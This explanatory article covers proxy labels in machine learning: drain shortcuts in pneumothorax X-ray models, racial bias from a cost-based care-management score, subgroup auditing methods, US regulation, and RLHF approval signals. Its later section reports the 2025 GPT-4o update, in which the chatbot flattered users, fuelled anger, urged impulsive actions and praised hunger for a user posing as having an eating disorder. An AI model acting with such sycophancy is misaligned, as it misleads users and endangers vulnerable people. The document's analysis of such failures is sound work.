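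The model was a reconstruction of CheXNet, a well-known research network trained on this collection, and was not a commercial product. A radiologist reviewed examples of its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. He then marked which films in the test set showed a drain, so the team could measure the model's performance on each group.

| Measure | All cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
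|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity, at a threshold that wrongly flags half of the non-cases | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Share of positive predictions that were correct | not reported | 0.90 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients. At the threshold in the table, the model missed 1% of treated cases and 15% of untreated ones.

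The three AUCs are not quite consistent with each other. If both groups had been compared with the same non-cases, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91. The calculations therefore probably used different comparison films. The gap between the groups is too large for this to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

### How a drain can stand in for a collapsed lung

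On an X-ray, a chest drain is a dense tube with sharp edges, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line that even radiologists overlook. The drain and the line often appear together in training images under the same label, so a network can lower its loss by learning to detect drains, and then gains little from learning to detect the line. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

The Munich data give an idea of how far the shortcut could take a model. Rueckel and colleagues collected 3,062 films of patients lying on their backs. Tubes appeared in 74.9% of the films with a pneumothorax on one side, but in only 12.7% of the films with no pneumothorax. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a tube. For a yes/no rule like this one, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity and the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone:

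AUC = (0.749 + 0.873) / 2 = 0.81

The tube detector would have an AUC of 0.94 on patients with a tube and 0.44, worse than chance, on patients without one. Rueckel and colleagues report that established algorithms trained only on public data reached an AUC of at most 0.778 on their films. This doesn't prove those algorithms detected only tubes, since films of patients lying down are also hard to read. But a model can have a respectable overall AUC on such data without learning anything about lungs.

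In a more direct test, the researchers also changed the comparison films, checking whether algorithms could tell films of untreated pneumothoraces from films that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. An early version of their own algorithm did no better than chance, whatever the size of the pneumothorax.

To address this, people outlined the collapsed area on the training films, and the network learned to mark that area as well as to classify whether a lung had collapsed. The early version had outlines for 47% of its positive training films, and the final version had them for all of them.

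| Version | AUC, all one-sided cases | AUC, with a tube | AUC, without a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Final | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap shrank from about 17 points to 6. The outlines probably account for some of this, but the final version also trained on films from more hospitals, including a small number from the hospital that supplied the test films, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Outlines might also discourage shortcuts that nobody has noticed, because the annotator only has to know what a pneumothorax looks like. Several members of the team worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment.

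### How much of the failure the label explains

The untreated pneumothoraces that the network missed in ChestX-ray14 are mistakes under the existing label scheme, because a model that predicted every label perfectly would find them all. The merged label contributed to these mistakes by rewarding the network for detecting treatment. It also made them hard to notice, since nobody could calculate accuracy for untreated patients until a radiologist had marked which X-rays showed chest drains.

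Even a model that labeled every X-ray correctly would not separate treated patients from untreated ones. In a hospital with the same mix of patients as the test set, four out of five alerts would be for people who already had a drain. An untreated patient could wait behind several treated ones, and fixing the order would require a separate label or a rule that checks for drains.

Part of the accuracy gap would probably remain under any labelling scheme. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and that this may exaggerate the difference between the groups. Treated patients can also still be at risk, because a drain can block or slip. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described treated pneumothoraces as "usually benign" in the preprint, which seems more accurate than "benign", the wording in the published paper.

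### Similar gaps in other images

The researchers looked for hidden stratification in two other medical datasets. One was a set of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, on which a network had learned to detect hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 0.981 overall but 0.900 for subtle fractures and 0.911 for cervical fractures, a less common type that crosses the neck of the thigh bone. Both differences were statistically significant, but only 38 of the 643 fractures in the test were subtle, so the result for subtle fractures depends on about four missed cases. Those four would still be about a third of all the fractures the network missed, although subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total.

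The other dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs that radiologists labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The "abnormal" label covers broken bones, metal implants, tumours and worn joints. A network trained on 13,942 cases had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints. Worn joints were the most common of the subclasses the team measured, so rarity cannot explain the low score. The recorded labels were part of the problem. A radiologist who reviewed them found that 92% of fractures had been labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports.

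They also think the MURA gap has little clinical importance, because worn joints are rarely unexpected or urgent. Yet the AUC gap between MURA's best and worst subclasses was 22 points, larger than the 17-point gap for pneumothorax. The harm from a difference in accuracy therefore depends largely on what doctors would do differently for each subclass.

To test possible causes under controlled conditions, the team trained a network on the 20 group labels of CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy on each of the 100 original categories. In some groups, accuracy on the worst category was more than 30 points lower than on the whole group. When the team shuffled the categories within each group, the variation in accuracy between them fell by 66% on average, so most of it reflected real differences between the subjects of the photographs.

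They then made one category rarer or its labels less reliable. The figures below are accuracies at choosing the right group.

| Change to the training data | Dolphins | All sea mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Removed 75% of the category's images | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| Gave 25% of the category's images a wrong group label | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

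Removing most of the mountains lowered the score on mountains by 19 points but the score on outdoor scenes by only 5. Someone who tracked only the outdoor-scene score might not think the drop worth investigating.

### Three ways to find a hidden subclass

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for subclasses on which a model does badly. All three apply to the test set, so a hospital or regulator can use them without relabelling the much larger training set.

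In schema completion, experts list the subclasses that matter and label the test images with them, as the team did for hip fractures. Professional bodies could agree on such lists and require developers to report results for each subclass. The method fails if the experts leave out an important subclass, and new treatments or diseases can make a good list out of date. Labelling every combination of age, severity, location and equipment would also take more time than most radiologists have.

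In an error audit, someone looks for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. The auditor doesn't need a list of subclasses in advance and labels only what seems suspicious. But the result depends on what one person notices, and a rare subclass may produce too few errors for anyone to see a pattern, even if the model gets nearly all of its cases wrong.

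The third method automates the search. The team grouped the embeddings of each label's test images into two to five clusters, then picked out pairs of clusters with very different error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 84% of the films in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. The network's embeddings had separated treated from untreated patients even though no label distinguished them. Sohoni and colleagues built GEORGE on the same idea.

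On MURA, the clusters barely separated out the metal implants, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. Clustering can find a subclass only if the embeddings separate it from the rest.

### A commercial system trained on 124 findings

If a missing label caused the problem, a model that learns to recognise drains as a separate finding should do better. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, 2021) examined a product of this kind, Annalise CXR, which detects 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains, fractures and air under the skin.

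The researchers reanalysed results from an earlier test of the product. Three specialist radiologists had labelled each case, with access to the patient's other scans and reports. The researchers recalculated the AUC within groups that lacked a possible shortcut, such as a drain or a broken rib. They also checked films of patients who were not upright, because a pneumothorax looks different when someone is lying down.

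| Cases tested | Simple pneumothorax: number | AUC | Tension pneumothorax: number | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,557 | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No fracture or rib removal | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

The researchers had decided to treat a fall of more than 0.05 in AUC as clinically significant, and no group had a fall close to that size. A program that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.5 among patients without them, so this system must have learned other signs of pneumothorax. Hidden stratification of the kind found in the CheXNet copy can therefore be avoided.

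The study cannot establish that the 124 labels were responsible for the result, because nobody trained the same network on the same films without them. Seah and colleagues note that the largest fall was among patients who were not upright, the only one of the four groups without a label in training. They call this circumstantial evidence, since a pneumothorax is also harder to see in those patients. The system's high accuracy may also have helped, because a network that can already recognise a pneumothorax improves less by using a shortcut.

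Caution is also warranted because the test cases came from the same population as the training data, and only 65 simple and 39 tension cases had no drain. AUC can also miss differences that matter at the threshold used in practice. In the hip-fracture test, sensitivity differed significantly between kinds of fracture, but AUC did not. A hospital would want to know the product's sensitivity for untreated patients at the hospital's own threshold.

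Annalise.ai, the company behind the product, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who led the earlier research, was one of the other two and declared no competing interests. The company now markets these products under the name Harrison.ai, according to its page on the study by Seah and colleagues. Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax* that the company's pneumothorax model is part of a triage device cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The findings on the CheXNet copy are not about that device.

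### Good on average at a new hospital

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a large share of patients, models with higher accuracy on their original data can have lower accuracy on new data. Researchers have often found that accuracy on the two rises together, which suggests that a hospital can choose the model that is best on average, but that model may be worse for these patients.

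The researchers trained 1,800 networks on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 films from another source. The networks had to choose between "finding" and "no finding". "Finding" is a far broader merged label than "pneumothorax". Across all the new films, the networks' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation. In a subset of 55,000 films, about 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so networks that did better on the original data tended to do worse on these films.

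Because a search through so many films could find an odd subset by luck, the researchers chose the films using one group of networks and measured the correlation on another. The correlation stayed negative even when the two groups had different designs. It was positive in random subsets and near zero in subsets of the most frequently misclassified films, so difficulty alone did not produce the reversal.

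*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT report on the work, quotes team member Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The lower figure comes from a collection of photographs and drawings, and the upper one from the chest X-rays. Her claim goes further than the paper. A correlation of −0.60 across 1,800 networks is a tendency that allows many exceptions, so it does not show that the single best network was the worst on those 55,000 films.

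The selected films differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed support devices, a category that includes tubes, and some conditions of the lining around the lungs. The difference in support devices would fit a problem with drains, but Salaudeen and colleagues did not identify which features the networks used. The method needs hundreds or thousands of trained networks, so a hospital with one purchased system could not repeat it.

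### Monitoring without subclass labels

A hospital with a single model can instead group its own X-rays and measure the model's accuracy in each group. Many hospitals already do something like this with recorded facts such as age and sex. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) compares grouping by recorded facts with automatic grouping.

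They adapted a method called DOMINO. It combines each image's embedding from a separate, general-purpose network with the prediction of the model under test, then groups images that are alike in both respects, forming 15 groups in this study. The grouping needs no diagnoses, but the hospital needs correct labels for at least a sample to calculate accuracy. In a trial with artificial marks added to chest films, the method found groups whose accuracy matched the true effect of a mark the researchers had hidden from it.

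The model's task was to detect an enlarged heart on unaltered chest films. Its accuracy was around 90% for most of the automatic groups but below 60% for some. Dividing the patients by the 20 recorded attributes produced no group with accuracy that low, and the automatic groups did not match sex, age or ethnicity.

This comparison somewhat favours DOMINO. Splitting patients into 15 groups will usually produce a wider range of accuracies than splitting them into men and women. Because DOMINO also groups images by the model's predictions, it can gather many similar errors together. In a second test, on skin lesions, it found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones on which the model was 5% accurate, so the model must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant. A clinic would want to know about such a group, but it may be just a list of false alarms with no other feature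 in common.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to produce groups that doctors can interpret. Their method, CAPRA, starts from a list of named properties such as age band, sex, image quality and the angle of the X-ray. Separate models estimate these properties from each image. CAPRA then corrects the estimates using a small set of images with recorded values, and gives less weight to uncertain estimates. For example, if an image is estimated to be equally likely to show a man or a woman, the estimate of sex has a reliability of zero. A hospital can then measure errors by age band or image quality even when nobody recorded those properties.

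The estimated groups can also guide retraining, with mixed results. Li and colleagues added CAPRA to five existing training methods on a chest X-ray task and measured accuracy in the worst group. Accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.3 points for four of the methods but fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for the fifth, DFR. DFR without CAPRA had the highest worst-group accuracy of the ten combinations.

CAPRA can check only the properties on its list. It would reveal a gap between patients with and without chest drains if somebody had added drains to the list and labelled some examples. DOMINO might group the untreated patients together even if nobody had labelled drains, but a radiologist would still have to look at the films and notice that the drains were missing.

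## Health-care spending: healthy and underserved patients under one low score

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programs for patients with complicated health problems. Enrolled patients may get a dedicated nurse, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems rank patients by a computer-generated risk score and concentrate on those near the top. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that such scores are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

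Ideally, a program would give extra care to the patients who would benefit most. No database records this benefit, because nobody can observe how the same person would fare both with and without the care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to record, so developers commonly train the scoring model to predict what each patient's care will cost the following year.

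### Spending as a proxy for need

Spending is a proxy label for need, much as the log of alarm-button presses was for dangerous smoke. Chatbot developers use thumbs-up clicks in a similar way. A proxy works well as long as it rises and falls with the real target, and spending mostly does, since sicker people tend to receive more care. It fails when something other than need changes how much care people get. As a rough model:

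expected cost = cost of the care a patient needs × share of that care the patient receives

Suppose one patient needs $4,000 of care and receives all of it. Another needs $12,000 of care but receives only a third, because she cannot take time off work and the clinic is two bus rides away. Each costs the insurer $4,000. A program that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score, although the second patient needs three times as much care.

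"Low expected cost" therefore groups healthy people, who can safely be left off the list, with ill but underserved people, who belong near the top. Better cost prediction cannot separate them, because their care costs the same.

### Patients with equal scores and unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. Their sample of primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 included 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured, 71.2% through commercial plans and 28.8% through Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people.

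The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy. In symbols, with R for the score and H for a measure of health, a score without racial bias in this sense satisfies

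E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E[H | R, Black] means the average health of Black patients with score R. They then ran the same check on cost, which is what the developers had trained the score to predict.

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of the score | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
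| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Patients with equal scores went on to cost roughly the same whatever their race, so an ordinary accuracy check would have found little wrong. But the score failed as a measure of health, because Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, make the general point that checks of this kind do not stop a model from preserving a bias already in the outcome it predicts.

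A count of chronic conditions misses any that a doctor hasn't diagnosed. The researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Differences in diagnosis are less likely to explain these results, although the measurements exist only for patients who were tested.

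The team used a simulation to estimate how the gap affected selection. They compared a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure shows how large the gap was, but it does not predict the effect of a better score. Every swap replaced a White patient with a Black patient, so a White patient who was ill but had a low score could never gain a place. The paper's abstract also describes 46.5% as the share "receiving additional help", but the simulation covers only automatic selection, and doctors and eligibility rules affected who enrolled.

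### Why the spending differed

Among patients in the sample with the same number of active chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. A simple comparison of average spending would have hidden this gap. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 per year against $7,540, but they were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2.

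Black patients also received different kinds of care, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

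Several of these barriers also affect poor White patients. A label based on spending can underrate anyone who receives less care than they need, and this study could measure that effect by race.

### Retraining on other labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

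| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. This result shows that the insurance claims contained enough information to do better, and that training on the cost label had not rewarded the model for using it. It is more direct evidence of a label's effect than the study of Annalise CXR could provide.

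Doctors reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile, so they could have made up for the score. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant by the paper's own test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. Much of the distinction between healthy and underserved patients could therefore still be recovered after scoring, but the doctors' review recovered very little of it.

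After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then changed only the label, using one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop the approach further for a future version of the product. The researchers had no financial ties to the manufacturer and were not paid for the collaboration.

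### The case for predicting cost

Cost is a convenient label because insurers already record it for every patient, in the same unit, and nobody has to judge how ill a person is. The organisations that pay for these programs also care about cost because they hope to save money. The manufacturer's choice was normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used risk scores, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies have built similar tools.

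Predicting spending is clearly right for some purposes. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year should predict next year's spending, because spending is the actual target and not a proxy for something else.

Even a manager who cares only about savings should choose patients by predicted avoidable cost rather than total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programs save money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to emergencies and hospital stays, and they raise spending on some other services, such as primary care. A planned hip replacement adds a great deal to a patient's expected cost, but a nurse's phone call will not make it unnecessary. The patients found by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. Its top group also included about 50%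 more Black patients.

The model trained on chronic conditions was the least accurate at predicting total cost, but it captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model, 18.2% against 18.7%. Changing the label therefore only slightly reduced performance on avoidable cost, the measure most relevant to what the programs do.

These alternatives are still proxies. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses, and one who avoids hospitals has few avoidable hospital costs. All three labels also rest on the assumption that the neediest patients gain most from the program, which the study did not test. Someone with advanced disease might need a lot of care but gain little from an extra nurse, while a newly diagnosed diabetic might gain a lot. Testing the assumption would require comparing similar patients who are and aren't in the program, preferably in a randomised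 trial.

Later research has looked for ways to detect a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method called AEquity and tests it on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The researchers report that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and equal to 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. A developer could make this comparison before building a full system, but the method can only compare labels that somebody has thought of and recorded.

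Past spending helps predict future spending partly because the same barriers to care persist from year to year. Using it as an input could therefore make a score better at predicting cost but worse at ranking need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the care-management case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score identifies.

### When the audit also merges people

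Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing Black and White patients, but those groups are broad labels too. The comparison cannot show whether the score was worse for some Black patients than for others, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out people's overlapping racial and ethnic identities.

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) measured how much such broad groups can hide, using clinical risk scores other than the cost score. Their data covered about 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients could describe themselves with a broad term such as "Asian" or a more specific one such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers compared four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) with 26 detailed ones. Within each broad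 group, patients who gave only the broad term counted as a separate detailed group.

They tested five scores. Two were existing formulas, NEWS and CART, which use vital signs and age to pick out the patients in most danger. The other three were machine-learning models that the team trained, one for each of three outcomes:

- admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits
- death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours, about 6%
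- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours, about 3%

The researchers evaluated the machine-learning models on four measures of performance, which gives 48 combinations of outcome, measure and broad group. In 34 of them, at least one detailed group differed significantly from its broad group after a correction for the number of tests. Performance often varied more within a broad group than between broad groups. On several outcomes and measures, for example, the five Asian groups differed more from one another than the four broad groups did.

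Some of the gaps may reflect how common an outcome is in each group rather than how well a model ranked patients. One of the four measures, AUPRC, summarises how many of the flagged patients have the outcome, and it tends to be lower in groups where the outcome is rarer. On AUPRC, the admission model did worse for Colombian, Mexican and South American patients than for Hispanic/Latino patients as a whole, and better for Salvadorans. But AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, showed significant differences on admission in only one of the four broad groups, while AUPRC showed them in three. Different admission rates may therefore explain part of the variation. False positive rates, which differed significantly within every broad group for every outcome, call for the same caution. If one group has higher typical risk than another, more of its members will score above a fixed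 threshold, including some who do not have the outcome.

These differences still affect patients. A hospital that checked only its "White" results would miss the significantly lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients on all three outcomes.

Dividing patients into detailed groups also leaves less data for each group, as any fine label scheme does. Only 250 patients identified as Cuban and 357 as Honduran, so estimates for them are much less certain. Most visits could not be divided any further, because patients gave only the broad term in 92% of visits in the White group and 83% in the Black group. Movva and colleagues recommend that hospitals collect and release more specific self-reported data, and that researchers be cautious when they find no gaps between broad racial groups.

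### US rules on decision tools in 2026

In 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race and ethnicity in health-care algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes the request and cites the care-management score as an example of the problem.

A more direct rule followed in May 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both software and paper flowcharts. Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Under the text in the online Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital or insurer covered by the rule must not discriminate through such tools. It must also make reasonable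 efforts to identify any tool with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The cost score did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would probably have to identify it under this rule for reasons unrelated to the spending label. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), suggested that hospitals ask vendors about inputs and test whether a tool's output changes with its measurement of race. Neither step would expose the problem with a cost label, but searching medical journals and auditing tools in real use, which the office also suggested, might. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the rule did not directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers a major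 source of AI bias in health care. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever a tool's inputs are, but it gives a hospital no particular reason to examine the label.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. All three remained in the regulations in July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the wider rule concerning gender identity in October 2025. It left the section on decision tools in place, and an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the provisions not struck out remain in force.

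Enforcement is less certain. In July 2026 HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. HHS will now act under Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will consider statistical gaps as possible evidence of intent. The cost score caused harm without apparent intent, since its developers had left race out.

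LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profits that care for older people, describes the change as limited to Title VI, so the Section 1557 duties formally remain in force. But the Section 1557 rule relies on Title VI's enforcement procedures, and the HHS announcement does not mention decision tools. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities, a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the department's enforcement plans unclear.

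## User feedback: different reasons for approval counted as one signal

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon next to a reply. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, useful or kind, or that it agreed with what the user already believed, but the recorded click is the same in each case. Like spending in the care-management score, the click is a proxy label, in this case for the quality of an answer.

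A user may approve of a chatbot's answer because it is correct or because it agrees with the user's mistake. Developers would want the chatbot to give more answers of the first kind and fewer of the second, but a training program that receives only the approval clicks will make both kinds more common.

### How a chatbot learns from approval

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two further stages. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

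People can't score every response during training, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

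p(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best fit gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. If 90% prefer A, the gap is about 2.2. The reward model minimises cross-entropy loss, as an image classifier does, and the loss has no term for who made a choice or why.

Agreement with the user seems to be one reason people approve of a response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that several commercial chatbots were sycophantic, favouring answers that affirmed a user's beliefs over more truthful ones. They also analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

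A mild preference like this can grow during training. RLHF usually includes a penalty that limits how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour. Suppose each answer is either agreeing or candid, and the reward model scores agreeing ones higher by d. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of an agreeing answer by e^(βd), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the chatbot originally agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer agreement, then d is 0.41. With β = 5, the trained chatbot agrees about two-thirds of the time.

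*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational, so it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination is responsible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises the paper's analysis of when amplification should occur: whether training raises or lowers agreement depends on whether agreement and learned reward rise together among the answers the original chatbot would give. To a first approximation, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

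### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what followed.

The updated model flattered people. OpenAI acknowledged in the second account that the model also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

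OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained in more detail that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps about a user) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was an additional reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

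In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Like the feedback used in training, these measures show that people liked or used a chatbot but not why, so they could not separate helpful answers from agreeable ones.

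Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

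It is unknown how much of the failure came from merging different reasons for approval. OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account includes a comparison that isolates the effect of the click data. The company's explanation suggests that the clicks probably contributed, but it also implies that the older reward signal could restrain sycophancy when it had enough influence.

Approval data can still be useful alongside other measures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's replies a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.95, and Love reactions were also associated with users staying longer. The high correlation shows that the model predicts the reaction well, but not that the reaction identifies good answers. The researchers recommend combining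 the score with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook had an earlier problem with feedback, even though its system recorded different kinds. In 2016 it added five emoji reactions to the "like" button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking software counted each as five likes when deciding which posts to show. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Washington Post*) traces the later changes using internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

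| Period | Weight of "angry", in likes | Weight of "love", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and so showed a stronger response, but that response could be negative. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once publicly told a user that people could click the angry face to show they disliked something. Clicking it made Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

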